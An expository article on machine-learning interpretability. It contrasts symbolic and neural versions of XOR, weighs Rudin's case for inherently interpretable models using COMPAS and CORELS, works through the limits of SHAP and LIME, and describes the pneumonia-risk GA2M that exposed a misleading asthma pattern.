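# Interpretability of symbolic and neural programs: why learned networks resist explanation and what counts as an explanation

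## Symbolic programs, neural networks and two kinds of explanation

Interpretability research asks how far people can understand what a computer model does and why it gives its answers. The question matters most where courts, hospitals and lenders rely on machine-learned models that nobody can read. Many researchers build tools to explain such models afterwards. Cynthia Rudin, in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), argued that people should instead use models they can read for serious decisions.

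The word "interpretable" is part of the problem. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) found that papers often called their models interpretable without defining the term, and concluded that it covers several different ideas. A very small example is enough to show how most of them differ.

### Exclusive-or, written twice

A symbolic program consists of discrete, named parts such as rules, conditions or lines of code. Take the function called exclusive-or, which has two inputs, x and y, each either 0 or 1. The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1, and 0 otherwise. As a rule:

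IF x = 1 AND y = 0 THEN output 1
ELSE IF x = 0 AND y = 1 THEN output 1
ELSE output 0

Anyone can run this program by hand, and it is easy to see what a change would do. For example, without the middle line, the program would output 1 only for x alone.

A neural network computes the same function by arithmetic. Each of its units holds a number called its activation, and each connection between units carries a number called a weight. The network computes a unit's activation by multiplying the activation of every unit that feeds into it by the weight on the connection, adding the results, and applying a simple formula to the sum. The simplest formula is a threshold, where the unit fires (activation 1) if the sum exceeds a fixed number and otherwise stays at 0. Units between the inputs and the output are called hidden units.

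Exclusive-or needs at least one hidden unit. Suppose the inputs fed straight into the output unit, with weights a and b and a threshold t. The unit must stay off when both inputs are 0, so t cannot be negative. It must fire for either input alone, so a and b must each exceed t. But then a + b also exceeds t, and the unit fires when both inputs are 1, when it should stay off. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation*, explained that a network without hidden units gives similar outputs for similar inputs, whereas exclusive-or requires the same output for the least similar input pairs, such as (0, 0) and (1, 1).

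Two hidden units, h1 and h2, solve the problem:

- h1 fires if x + y exceeds 0.5
- h2 fires if x + y exceeds 1.5
- the output fires if h1 − h2 exceeds 0.5

| x | y | x + y | h1 | h2 | h1 − h2 | output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Every weight is 1 except the one from h2 to the output, which is −1. The whole program is six weights and three thresholds, and a person can read it: h1 means "at least one", h2 means "both", and the output means "at least one but not both".

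The network above can equally be read as counting the active inputs and checking whether the count is odd. Rumelhart and colleagues also trained networks on parity, the task of telling whether an odd number of inputs are on. In the typical solution, one hidden unit came on for one or more active inputs, another for two or more, and so on, with alternating positive and negative weights to the output. The network above is exactly this design for two inputs. Both readings give the same outputs for two inputs, but when two of three inputs are on, "at least one but not all" gives 1 and "an odd number" gives 0.

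In practice, a training procedure sets the weights. It starts from small random weights, runs the network on examples and measures the error, for instance as E = ½ Σ (t − o)², where t is now the target and o the actual output. For each weight w, it calculates the slope ∂E/∂w, which is how fast the error rises as w increases, and moves w a small step in the opposite direction: Δw = −η ∂E/∂w, where η sets the step size. This is called gradient descent. It cannot train threshold units, because a threshold has a slope of zero everywhere except at the jump, where it is infinite. Rumelhart and colleagues therefore used a smooth S-shaped curve, 1/(1 + e^−s), where s is the weighted sum plus a learned constant, the bias, which takes the place of the threshold.

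They trained networks on exclusive-or hundreds of times, and all but two runs succeeded. One solution, reached after 558 passes through the four examples, had a single hidden unit, with the inputs also connected directly to the output. Its weights were −6.4 from each input to the hidden unit, −4.2 from each input to the output, and −9.4 from the hidden unit to the output. Both biases were positive, so each unit is on unless something turns it off. When both inputs are 0, the hidden unit stays on and turns the output off. One active input turns the hidden unit off, but its −4.2 weight to the output is too weak to turn that off too, so the output stays on. Two active inputs together turn both units off. The network computes the same function as before, but its hidden unit now stands for "neither", which is not a step in the written rule or a unit in the tidy network.

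The four examples don't favour one set of weights over the other. Tripling both h1's incoming weights and its threshold would also leave the tidy network's behaviour unchanged. Coetzee and Stonick (1996), in *488 Solutions to the XOR Problem*, searched the error surfaces of small networks for points where the slope is zero in every direction, and found a very large number. Most were saddle points rather than working networks, so the title overstates the number of real solutions, but it gives some idea of how many zero-slope points there are even for a toy problem.

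### Programs below the level of concepts

The tidy network is unusual because each hidden unit has a name. The term for the more common situation comes from *On the proper treatment of connectionism* (Smolensky, 1988); connectionism is the modelling of thought with neural networks. Smolensky wrote that a network's connection strengths "play the role of the program in a conventional computer", and in this sense they can be called a neural program. This raised the question of what such a program is about.

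The symbols in a symbolic program refer to the things people talk about when they describe the task, such as moves and pieces in a chess program. In the networks Smolensky had in mind, a concept corresponds to a pattern of activation over many units, and each unit takes part in many such patterns. He called the individual activations subsymbols, because together they make up what a symbolic program would treat as one symbol, and he called this kind of computing subsymbolic. His example was a network that turned English verbs into their past tense. People describe that task with words like "go" and "went", but the network represented "go" as a large pattern over phonetic features such as "roundedness preceded by frontalness and followed by backness".

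From this Smolensky drew the strong hypothesis that human intuition has no complete, formal and precise description in terms of everyday concepts. Any description in those terms will be incomplete, qualitative or only approximate, much as classical mechanics approximates quantum mechanics. He offered this as a conjecture about minds and expected the evidence to take at least a decade. It may not hold for a given artificial network, and it is clearly false for the exclusive-or network.

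Smolensky argued that running as ordinary code on an ordinary computer doesn't make a neural network a symbolic program, because the symbols in that code stand for activations and weights rather than anything in the task. This seems right. A programmer can read every line of the code that multiplies the weights and still not know why the network turned "go" into "went".

### Black boxes and ways of explaining them

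Rudin separates two reasons people call a model a black box. It may be too complicated for anyone to follow, or its owner may keep it secret. These problems need different remedies, because outsiders who have access to a complicated model at least know which variables it uses and can examine its parts. A secret model may be simple enough to fit on a card, yet outsiders may be unable even to run test cases on it. Some models are both complicated and secret. Rudin points out that owners have a reason to make a secret model complicated, since rivals could easily reconstruct a simple one.

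There are likewise two ways to explain a model. An inherently interpretable model is constrained in advance so that people can follow its actual computation. The constraint depends on the field. It might limit the number of rules, or require that predicted risk never fall as some measurement rises. A post-hoc explanation is produced after training and is separate from the model's own computation. Often it is a surrogate, a simpler model fitted to imitate the black box's outputs. It can also be a picture marking the parts of an image that mattered, or a paragraph of text. Lipton observes that people explain their own decisions this way too, by talking about them while the workings of their brains stay hidden.

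Claims that a system is inherently interpretable need to be checked. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) cite the example of attention, a mechanism in language networks that gives each word a numerical weight. Researchers treated these weights as a built-in explanation of the network's answers until several studies cast doubt on whether the weights reflected how the network reached those answers.

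Either route explains the model rather than the world. Lipton gives the example of a linear model that predicts flu risk by adding up weighted factors. The weight on vaccination may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy and weak immunity. Someone who reads a positive weight has understood the model correctly, but would be wrong to conclude that vaccines cause flu.

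### Faithful, or easy to follow

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computes. A model or explanation is simulatable if a person can use it to work out the model's output by hand in a reasonable time.

An explanation can be simulatable without being faithful. For example, the trained exclusive-or network could be explained by the rule "output 1 for x without y, or for y without x". The rule is easy to follow and gets all four cases right, but it doesn't describe the steps inside the network, which has no unit that tests for "x without y" and whose one hidden unit detects "neither x nor y". Conversely, a complete printout of the weights of a network with a billion connections leaves nothing out, but nobody could calculate an answer from it.

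So matching outputs do not establish faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg found that much of the research assumes that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The two exclusive-or networks are a counterexample, at least if "reasoning" includes the intermediate steps.

Convincing people is also a poor test of an explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would improve users' decisions by helping them judge when to trust the model, but would have no connection with how it works. Because every explanation simplifies, they expect no method to be strictly faithful everywhere, and propose measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes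 faithfulness as an open validation problem, because the available tests rest on different assumptions and their results can vary from one task or model to another.

Simulatability depends heavily on a program's size, and much less on whether it is symbolic or neural. A person can run the tidy exclusive-or network in their head, but not a list of ten thousand rules. Lipton concluded that neither rule systems nor decision trees (branching sequences of yes-or-no questions) are inherently interpretable, and that a large one may be less transparent than a compact network. Researchers who want a simulatable model have to constrain it. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), for example, limited the depth of standard decision trees in its experiments so that a person could take in the whole model at once.

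Looking inside a network may not settle which explanation of it is right. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this on exclusive-or, using a network with two hidden layers of three units each. They ran every possible circuit, meaning a subset of the units and connections that leads from input to output, as if it were a network of its own. Eighty-five circuits computed exclusive-or perfectly. They then looked for ways to label the units in each of these circuits as logic gates, such as "and" or "or", consistently with the activations. They found an average of 535.8 such labellings per circuit, or about 45,500 explanations in all, most of them incompatible with one another.

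Networks this small may be a special case, and the number of explanations fell when Méloux and colleagues trained one network on several functions at once. But they argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in large networks has to show why. They also allow that uniqueness may not matter if an explanation is only meant to help predict or change the network's behaviour.

Exclusive-or has only four possible inputs, and what it computes is well known. The programs that people use or study, from those that score the risk of re-arrest to large language models, have far more possible inputs, and what they compute is not generally known. What makes such programs hard to explain, and what would count as explaining them, remain open questions.

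## Predicting re-arrest: COMPAS, a three-rule list and Rudin's argument

Judges and parole boards in many parts of the United States see a computed risk score before they decide whether to release someone. One of the best-known scores comes from COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions). Its maker, Northpointe (now called equivant), keeps the exact formula secret. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica accused COMPAS of bias against Black defendants, and Rudin later made it her main example in arguing against black boxes.

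### The score and the list

Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, pieced together how COMPAS works from its documentation. A questionnaire collects 137 variables. Some cover age and criminal record, and others cover money and work, such as how hard the defendant finds it to get a job above the minimum wage. The software groups answers into subscales and adds these to two age terms. The company's guide for practitioners gives this formula for the risk of violent re-offending:

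score = (age × −w) + (age at first arrest × −w) + (history of violence × w) + (vocation and education × w) + (history of noncompliance × w)

Each w is a weight, which may differ from term to term, and the company does not publish the weights. A final step converts the total to a whole number from 1 to 10 by comparing it with the local population. Experts designed COMPAS from surveys and criminological research rather than with a standard learning algorithm, and it isn't a neural network.

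Even the number of inputs to COMPAS is disputed. equivant's 2018 reply to critics, *Official Response to Science Advances*, put it at six and said that most of the 137 variables serve a separate assessment of the defendant's needs. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020), in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, accepted that the violence score uses at most 26 of the 137. The figures may be compatible, since one input can be a subscale that combines a dozen answers.

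Angelino, Larus-Stone and colleagues (2017), in *Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data*, wanted to know whether a readable model could predict as well. They wrote an algorithm called CORELS, which learns lists of if-then rules, and ran it on ProPublica's records of 6,907 people from Broward County, Florida. It found this list:

IF age is 18–20 AND sex is male THEN predict arrest within two years
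ELSE IF age is 21–23 AND there are 2–3 prior offences THEN predict arrest
ELSE IF there are more than 3 prior offences THEN predict arrest
ELSE predict no arrest

To compare the two, Angelino and colleagues split the records into ten parts, and in each of ten rounds trained a list on nine parts and tested it on the tenth. The lists were wrong for 33.5% of people on average, and COMPAS for 34.0%, counting a medium or high score (5 or more) as a prediction of re-offending. The results varied by almost two percentage points from round to round, so the difference is too small to show that either is more accurate. The lists varied slightly from the one above. Most had 21–22 as the age range in the second rule, and some had an extra rule for ages 23–25.

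Neither error rate is impressive. About 46% of the people in the data faced a new charge within two years, so predicting "no arrest" for everybody would be wrong that often. But more complicated learning methods did no better on these records, and a list that used only age and prior offences was about as accurate.

The comparison is somewhat tilted in the list's favour. CORELS learned from data on the same county in which it was tested, while COMPAS was built for general use and had its ten risk levels reduced to a yes-or-no prediction. equivant raised a related concern about a different two-factor model, suspecting that its designers had tested it on the same data they used to develop it. That concern doesn't apply to CORELS, because Angelino and colleagues kept training and test records separate, but it is still unclear how well the list would do in another county.

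### How CORELS certifies the best list

CORELS looks for the list with the lowest value of

R = error + λK

where "error" is the fraction of training cases the list gets wrong, K is the number of rules, and λ is the price of a rule. For Broward County, Angelino and colleagues set λ to 0.005. A rule therefore has to correct more than 0.5% of the training cases to be worth having, or about 31 people out of 6,217.

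The algorithm could build rules from about 122 conditions, such as "male and aged 18–20". These make some 1.8 million ordered lists of three rules and 211 million of four. The best list can have at most 100 rules, because a longer list's penalties would add up to more than 0.5, while a list with no rules, which gives everyone the more common answer, is wrong at most half the time. This still leaves far too many lists to try one by one.

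CORELS gets around this by discarding whole families of lists at once. Suppose it has chosen the first two rules of a list. No later rule can change the predictions for people those rules cover, and each further rule adds to the penalty. The share of cases misclassified so far plus the penalty so far is therefore a lower bound on R for every list that begins this way. If the best complete list found so far has R = 0.350, and the two opening rules misclassify 34.2% of all training cases, the bound is 0.342 + 0.010 = 0.352. This exceeds 0.350, so CORELS can discard every list with that opening without evaluating them.

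Further shortcuts remove rules that apply to too few people to justify the penalty for adding them, and keep only the best ordering of any set of opening rules. When no openings are left to check, the best list found so far must be optimal. Rudin reports that this took under a minute on the Broward County data.

The certificate covers only these training records, these conditions and this λ. It doesn't guarantee that the list will predict well for new people, or that no other type of model would do better. It is useful because it rules out a bad search as the reason for a bad result. Rudin points out that older methods, which add one condition at a time, might end up with 200 conditions when five would be enough. Someone who had tried only those methods could easily conclude that readable models don't work.

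### Rudin's objections to post-hoc explanation

Given a list like this, Rudin sees no reason to keep a black box and explain it afterwards. Her argument about faithfulness runs as follows:

1. An explanation that was completely faithful to a black box would equal the black box.
2. In that case nobody would need the black box, only the explanation.
3. So an explanation of a black box that people still need must be wrong for some inputs.
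4. Users don't know which inputs, so they can trust neither the explanation nor the black box.

The first step is too strong because a rule and a network can compute the same function, as with exclusive-or, yet differ greatly in how easy they are to read. Someone could write the three-rule list as a network of threshold units that gives the same answer for everyone. A person who had only the network would learn a great deal from the list, which would always match the network's output. For some networks, researchers have recovered code that behaves identically.

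Rudin could reply that anyone with such a list should use it and throw the network away, which seems right for a bail decision. But that is a reason to replace the network, and it doesn't show that the explanation must be wrong. If faithfulness means matching the network's internal steps as well as its outputs, the list does fall short. Even then, an explanation can be incomplete without being false. "COMPAS does not take the current charge into account" is true and useful, though it describes very little of the model. Rudin's argument works best against approximate surrogates, which are simple because they ignore some of what the black box does.

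Rudin's second objection is that a correct explanation can still leave out how the model uses the information. A saliency map, which highlights the parts of an image that affected a network's output, does not show how the network used them.

The third concerns facts outside the database. A judge usually knows things that a score leaves out, such as the details of the crime or a place on a drug treatment programme. To combine these with the score, the judge has to know which facts it already includes and how much each one counts. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current charge, so a man charged with kidnapping who had no earlier offences received the lowest possible score. Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. The three-rule list makes the omission obvious, but it doesn't help much with the weighing, because a yes or no gives the judge no scale on which to place a treatment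 programme. A points system, which Rudin also recommends, would do better.

Her last objection is that black boxes with explanations add steps at which people make mistakes. Suppose typists get 1% of entries wrong, independently of one another. About 73% of forms with 130 entries would then contain at least one mistake (1 − 0.99^130). If only 26 entries affect the score, the chance that at least one of them is wrong is 23%, and for the three entries in the rule list it is 3%. Not every mistake changes the score. An explanation also gives people looking for faults a second model to check.

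The typing example is about long forms, and a model can be long without being opaque. Angelino and colleagues mention that officials have miscalculated even the Public Safety Assessment, a fully public score with nine factors, in serious criminal cases. But secrecy makes mistakes harder to correct. Rudin and colleagues describe Glenn Rodríguez, a prisoner who found an error on his COMPAS form after being denied parole. He could not show that the error had affected his score, because he could not see the formula, and the decision stood.

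### LIME and SHAP

Two of the most widely used methods for explaining individual predictions are LIME and SHAP. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin published LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) in 2016. It builds a small surrogate around a single case:

1. Take the case to be explained, say a 20-year-old man with no prior offences.
2. Make many altered copies of it, with a different age, sex or number of priors.
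3. Run the black box on every copy and record the outputs.
4. Give each copy a weight according to how similar it is to the original.
5. Fit a simple model, usually a weighted sum of a few inputs, to the outputs, so that errors on the most similar copies count most.
6. Report the weights in this simple model as the explanation.

If the black box were the three-rule list, LIME would probably show that the man's age and sex both contributed to the prediction of "arrest". The explanation can change depending on how the user measures similarity in step 4. Step 3 also requires running the black box at will, which outsiders cannot do with COMPAS.

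SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017, divides a prediction among the inputs by a rule from game theory for sharing a payout among players. Let v(J) be the average output of the model when the inputs in the set J keep this person's values and the rest take random values from the population. The share of input j is

Φj = Σ [ |J|! (d − |J| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(J with j added) − v(J) ]

where d is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every set J that leaves out j. In words, reveal the person's inputs one at a time, note how much the average output changes when j is revealed, and average that change over all possible orders.

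A small case shows the arithmetic. Take a model that consists of the first rule alone, with output 1 for men aged 18–20 and 0 for everyone else. Suppose that 10% of the population is aged 18–20 and 80% is male, and that age and sex are independent. For a man of 20:

| Inputs revealed | Average output |
|---|---|
| none | 0.08 |
| age | 0.80 |
| sex | 0.10 |
| age and sex | 1.00 |

Revealing age raises the average output by 0.72 if age comes first and by 0.90 if it comes second, so age gets the mean of the two, 0.81. Sex gets 0.11, the mean of 0.02 and 0.20. The two values add up to 0.92, the difference between this man's output and the population average.

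The calculation is correct, but anyone who saw only the two shares might think that sex hardly mattered, when in fact a woman of 20 would get 0. A very different model could start at −0.45 and add 0.9 for being aged 18–20 and 0.55 for being male. It would also give this man 1, with exactly the same SHAP values, but it would give a woman of 20 a score of 0.45. This illustrates Rudin's second objection, that SHAP values show how much each input contributed but not how the model combined them.

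In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) formalized this kind of ambiguity and proved theorems about it. They begin with all the models a user considers possible. The prediction for one person rules out some of them, and the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if it further narrows down what the model could predict for a random sample of other cases.

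SHAP fails this test for decision trees of unlimited depth. A person's SHAP values depend only on the model's average output and its outputs for cases that share at least one exact input value with that person. A deep enough tree can isolate any finite number of other cases in tiny regions that avoid those values, and assign them any outputs, without changing the explanation. Limiting the depth makes SHAP informative. Gradients, which measure how fast the output changes as each input changes, are also uninformative if the model can be any differentiable function, but become informative if there is a limit on how quickly the gradient can change. Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations can be useful for every case only if the model is already simple.

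The test is about what a user can conclude with certainty. Someone who thinks very jagged models are unlikely could still learn something from SHAP, but their conclusion would depend partly on that belief. An explanation passes the test if it rules out even a tiny part of the model's possible behaviour, so the negative results are more informative than the positive ones. Günther and colleagues accept that explanations may still help with debugging or exploring data, and are more worried about legal and safety-critical uses. A further risk in those settings is that whoever supplies such explanations can deliberately make them misleading.

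### What ProPublica's regression could show

ProPublica had COMPAS scores for real defendants but could not run the software, so it fitted its own model to the scores. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* (2016) describes the model, a logistic regression, which adds up weighted factors and converts the total into a probability. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that Black defendants were 45% more likely to get a higher score after adjusting for criminal history, later re-offending, age and gender.

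It is tempting to conclude that COMPAS itself takes race into account. A toy example shows why this doesn't follow. Suppose a score depends only on age: 4 points at age 20, 1 point at 40 and 0 at 60. The data contain two people from group A, both aged 20, and two from group B, aged 40 and 60. A regression that treats age as a straight line will find this formula:

score = 3 − 0.05 × age + 2 (if in group A)

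The regression reproduces all four scores exactly, but it adds two points for belonging to group A, which the real score ignores. The real score drops more steeply between 20 and 40 than the straight line does, and the group term makes up the difference.

Rudin and colleagues found signs that the COMPAS score also depends nonlinearly on age. If the formula in the guide were true, the lowest scores at each age should fall on a straight line, since they generally belong to people with no earlier record. Instead they fell on a curve. Rudin and colleagues estimated that the general score drops by 0.056 a year up to age 33 and by only 0.021 a year after 50. Black defendants in the Broward data were younger on the whole, so a model that assumes a straight line for age could easily have attributed some of the effect of youth to race. However, the ages of the two groups overlap, and the distortion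 could be small or even go the other way. The curve makes ProPublica's race coefficient unreliable, but it doesn't show that the true coefficient is zero.

Another problem is that ProPublica had none of the questionnaire answers on work, education or drug use. If those answers are correlated with race, race will partly stand in for them in the regression.

To account for the bend in the age curve, Rudin and colleagues subtracted their estimate of the curve from the scores and trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder, with and without race as an input. Adding race reduced the error slightly in all eight comparisons. For the general score, the typical error of a random forest, which averages many decision trees, fell from 0.533 to 0.524. They concluded that COMPAS has at most a weak dependence on race after accounting for age and criminal history. Because the error fell every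 time, a weak dependence fits their numbers at least as well as none. They also acknowledge that they reconstructed the age curve from outside the company, and only the company could check it. The criminologists Flores, Lowenkamp and Bechtel had already argued, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, that ProPublica had failed to show racial bias in COMPAS.

ProPublica had also reported that COMPAS wrongly labelled Black defendants as likely re-offenders more often than white ones. Angelino and colleagues found much the same pattern in the CORELS lists, which do not use race. Black defendants in the data were younger than white defendants and had more past crimes, an average of 4.4 against 2.6. One can still object that a score built on age and past crimes is unfair, but with the list both sides can see the rules they are arguing about.

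### The company's reply

Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for Northpointe in 2020. Rudin and colleagues quote them as calling the formula in the guide a "clearly informal description" that was never meant as a technical specification. Rudin and colleagues objected that the formula is an equation, and that reporters and officials could easily take it as one. Jackson and Mendoza seem to concede that COMPAS may transform age before using it, which would explain the bend.

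Jackson and Mendoza also wrote that every agency using COMPAS already has full access to its variables, logic and scoring. This would weaken the charge of secrecy where judges are concerned, but the claim doesn't cover the people being scored. Rudin and colleagues also cite a Wisconsin case in which the court required reports to warn that the company had withheld how it weighs the factors.

The company also complained that Rudin's team confused the complexity of a method with the complexity of a model, and both with secrecy. CORELS does rely on an elaborate search, but Rudin and colleagues answered that only the finished model has to be simple. That is fair, because a judge who applies three rules need not know how anyone found them. The company seems to be right that secrecy is a separate matter. Rudin and colleagues report that it describes COMPAS as a logistic regression on a small set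 of transformed inputs, and a model like that could be both secret and simple.

One of Northpointe's technical criticisms was that the original study had used charges, whereas COMPAS counts arrests. When Rudin and colleagues redid that part with arrests, the link between the score and criminal history became somewhat clearer. Their earlier impression that COMPAS hardly depends on criminal history may therefore have been partly due to the wrong data. They also reported that the company was trying to publish the model under a patent, and welcomed this as a big change.

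### A secret model and a complicated one

Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS would probably count as interpretable if its owner published it. Publication would have shown whether race was an input and how age affected the score, and it would have let Rodríguez work out whether the error on his form mattered. Publishing the weights of a large neural network would explain much less. COMPAS is therefore good evidence against secrecy in court and against trusting a surrogate built from outside, but weak evidence about networks that are open to inspection and still too complicated to follow.

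The three-rule list also matched complicated learning methods that were not secret, so its result is a little more general. But the result covers only one county and an outcome that no method predicts well. Rudin argues that a dataset often allows many different models of similar accuracy and that some of them are likely to be simple, so she expects readable models to perform comparably to complicated ones in many other fields.

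The stronger of Rudin's two policy proposals would ban black boxes from certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable model performs equally well. Selling a black box in such a case could count as a form of false advertising. Rudin acknowledges that the ban would hurt companies, since they couldn't charge for each use of three published rules, and suggests paying developers a lump sum to release their models to the public. She also warns that too broad a ban could drive firms out of areas where machine learning might help.

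Rudin's weaker proposal would require any organisation that introduces a black-box model to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This avoids having to decide in advance when two models perform equally well, which was hard to judge for COMPAS and CORELS. It would also make organisations try a readable model before claiming to need an opaque one. Under this rule, a county deciding whether to buy COMPAS would have seen the accuracy of a model like the three-rule list alongside the company's own figure.

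## Predicting pneumonia deaths: what a readable model reveals and what it costs

Choosing the three-rule list over COMPAS sacrifices little or no accuracy. Medical researchers faced a harder choice in the mid-1990s, when they trained several kinds of model to predict which pneumonia patients would die. Their neural networks predicted best, but the researchers decided the networks were too risky to use on patients. In *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015), Caruana, Lou and colleagues described this decision and applied a readable model to some of the same data.

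### The asthma rule

The project was meant to help hospitals decide which pneumonia patients to admit. They would admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients, which is cheaper and, for low-risk patients, safer.

The usual measure for such models is the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen patient who survived. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. On one of the project's datasets, the neural network scored 0.86 and logistic regression 0.77.

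Another method in the study learned if-then rules, which were less accurate than the network but which people could read. One rule predicted that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients.

The pattern was in the data. Hospitals usually sent asthma patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But the model was supposed to help decide who would get hospital care. A hospital that followed the rule might have sent asthma patients home without the intensive care that had lowered their death rate.

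The researchers assumed that the network had learned the same pattern. They could have tested this by running the network twice on each patient, with and without asthma, and they knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining it without the asthma patients. But they worried about the patterns they didn't know of. The network was more accurate than the rules, so it might have learned patterns the rules had missed. For example, if pregnant women also received aggressive treatment, the network might have learned that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers chose logistic regression instead. It had learned the asthma pattern too, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

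### A curve for every feature

Caruana and colleagues trained their new model on the records of 9,847 patients and tested it on another 4,352. Of these 14,199 patients, 1,542 (10.9%) died. Each record has 46 features, including age, blood pressure, laboratory results and findings from a chest X-ray.

The model is a generalised additive model, or GAM. It works like logistic regression but replaces each fixed weight with a curve, so the effect of age need not be a straight line:

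log(p / (1 − p)) = β + f1(x1) + f2(x2) + … + f46(x46)

Here p is the predicted probability of death, x1 to x46 are the patient's features, each f is a curve learned from the data, and β is a constant that sets the average risk. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of dying, so the contributions can add up to any number while p stays between 0 and 1.

Each curve depends on one feature, so anyone can plot it and read off that feature's contribution. The curve for age is flat at about −0.27 up to age 50, reaches 0 at about 70 and climbs to +0.35 at 86. A starting log-odds of −2.2 corresponds to a risk of about 10%. If a patient's other terms are all zero, being 86 raises the risk to 14%. A temperature above 41.5°C adds at least 1 more to the log-odds, which raises the risk to about 30% or more.

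A GAM cannot represent an effect that depends on two features together. GA2M extends the model with terms of the form fij(xi, xj), which a reader can view as heat maps. The algorithm first fits the single-feature curves, then ranks all 1,035 possible pairs by how well they account for the remaining errors. Caruana and colleagues kept ten pairs, for a total of 56 terms. The term for age and cancer shows that the youngest patients have the highest risk among those with cancer, while risk rises with age among the others.

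They also tried the method on a much larger problem, predicting which patients would return to hospital within 30 days. These are the AUCs on the test patients:

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.8432 | 0.7523 |
| Random forest | 0.8460 | 0.7671 |
| Boosted trees (LogitBoost) | 0.8493 | 0.7835 |
| GAM | 0.8542 | 0.7795 |
| GA2M | 0.8576 | 0.7833 |

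The comparison does not include the neural network, but Caruana and colleagues put the old network about 0.02 above logistic regression on this dataset, which would be roughly 0.86. According to the AAAS conference abstract *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the additive model was as accurate as the best of the old networks. If so, the researchers in the 1990s gave up accuracy only because nobody had yet developed a good enough readable model.

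### Editing the model

The GA2M learned that asthma lowers risk, as the older models had. A doctor who sees this in the plot can set the term to zero, or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk. Every term averages zero over the training patients, so removing one does not shift the average prediction.

The plots also revealed problems that had gone unnoticed in the 1990s study. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain both appeared to lower the risk of death, and Caruana and colleagues suspect that patients with these conditions, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. The heart-rate curve was flat between 40 and 120 beats per minute because someone had entered normal rates as 0, leaving no patients with a recorded rate in that range.

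Anyone editing the model has to rely on a doctor's judgement for the new asthma value, because the data contain little evidence about how asthma patients fare without intensive care. Related features such as wheezing may also carry part of the pattern, and they could take on more of it if someone deleted the asthma column and retrained the model. Caruana and colleagues warn that the curves show correlations and can change when the set of features changes.

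The readmission model also has more than 4,000 terms, which nobody would check one by one. Caruana and colleagues instead sorted the terms by how much each contributed to a particular patient's risk, and showed the top six for three patients. This helps a doctor treating one of those patients, but a mistake like the asthma one could easily go unnoticed among thousands of plots.

Test accuracy would not have exposed the asthma problem either. The test patients had received the same kind of care as the training patients, so a model scored better if it assigned asthma patients a low risk. Correcting the term would probably lower the AUC slightly while making the model safer.

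### Rudin's argument from many good models

Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict, at least for structured data with meaningful features. Her reason for expecting accurate readable models in many fields involves the Rashomon set, which consists of all models of a given kind that predict almost as well as the best one on the same data. The argument has four steps:

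1. Data are limited and outcomes partly random, so many different models predict about equally well.
2. If this set of models is large and varied, it probably includes some that a simpler model can approximate closely.
3. A close approximation to a good model is itself a good model.
4. The set therefore often contains a simple model that is about as accurate as the best.

A small example shows how this can work and how it can fail. Suppose that 800 patients take three yes-or-no tests, x, y and z, and that each of the eight possible combinations of results occurs in 100 patients. A rule predicts "ill" or "well" for each combination, so there are 2^8 = 256 possible rules. In each of the four groups with z = 1, 49 of the 100 patients are ill. For the groups with z = 0, consider two imaginary datasets:

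| x | y | Ill per 100, dataset A | Ill per 100, dataset B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30 | 30 |
| 0 | 1 | 30 | 70 |
| 1 | 0 | 70 | 70 |
| 1 | 1 | 70 | 30 |

In both datasets the best rule follows the majority in every group and is wrong for 316 patients, or 39.5%. Changing its prediction for one group adds two mistakes if the group has z = 1 and 40 if it has z = 0. If "almost as good" means within one percentage point, or eight mistakes, a rule in the Rashomon set can predict either outcome for the four groups with z = 1 but has to follow the majority in the other four. This leaves 2^4 = 16 rules for each dataset.

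For dataset A, one of the 16 rules is "ill if x = 1", which needs only one test and is wrong for 40.0% of patients. For dataset B, all 16 rules need more than one test because they have to compute the exclusive-or of x and y when z = 0. The best rule with at most one test is wrong for 49.5% of patients, so no such rule comes close to the 16 in accuracy. Step 2 therefore fails for dataset B, even though its Rashomon set is as large as dataset A's.

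In *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019), Semenova, Rudin and Parr therefore needed extra assumptions to prove that the set contains simpler models. In *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025), Rudin stated two conditions: the outcomes must be noisy enough, and simpler models must be able to represent the complex ones well enough.

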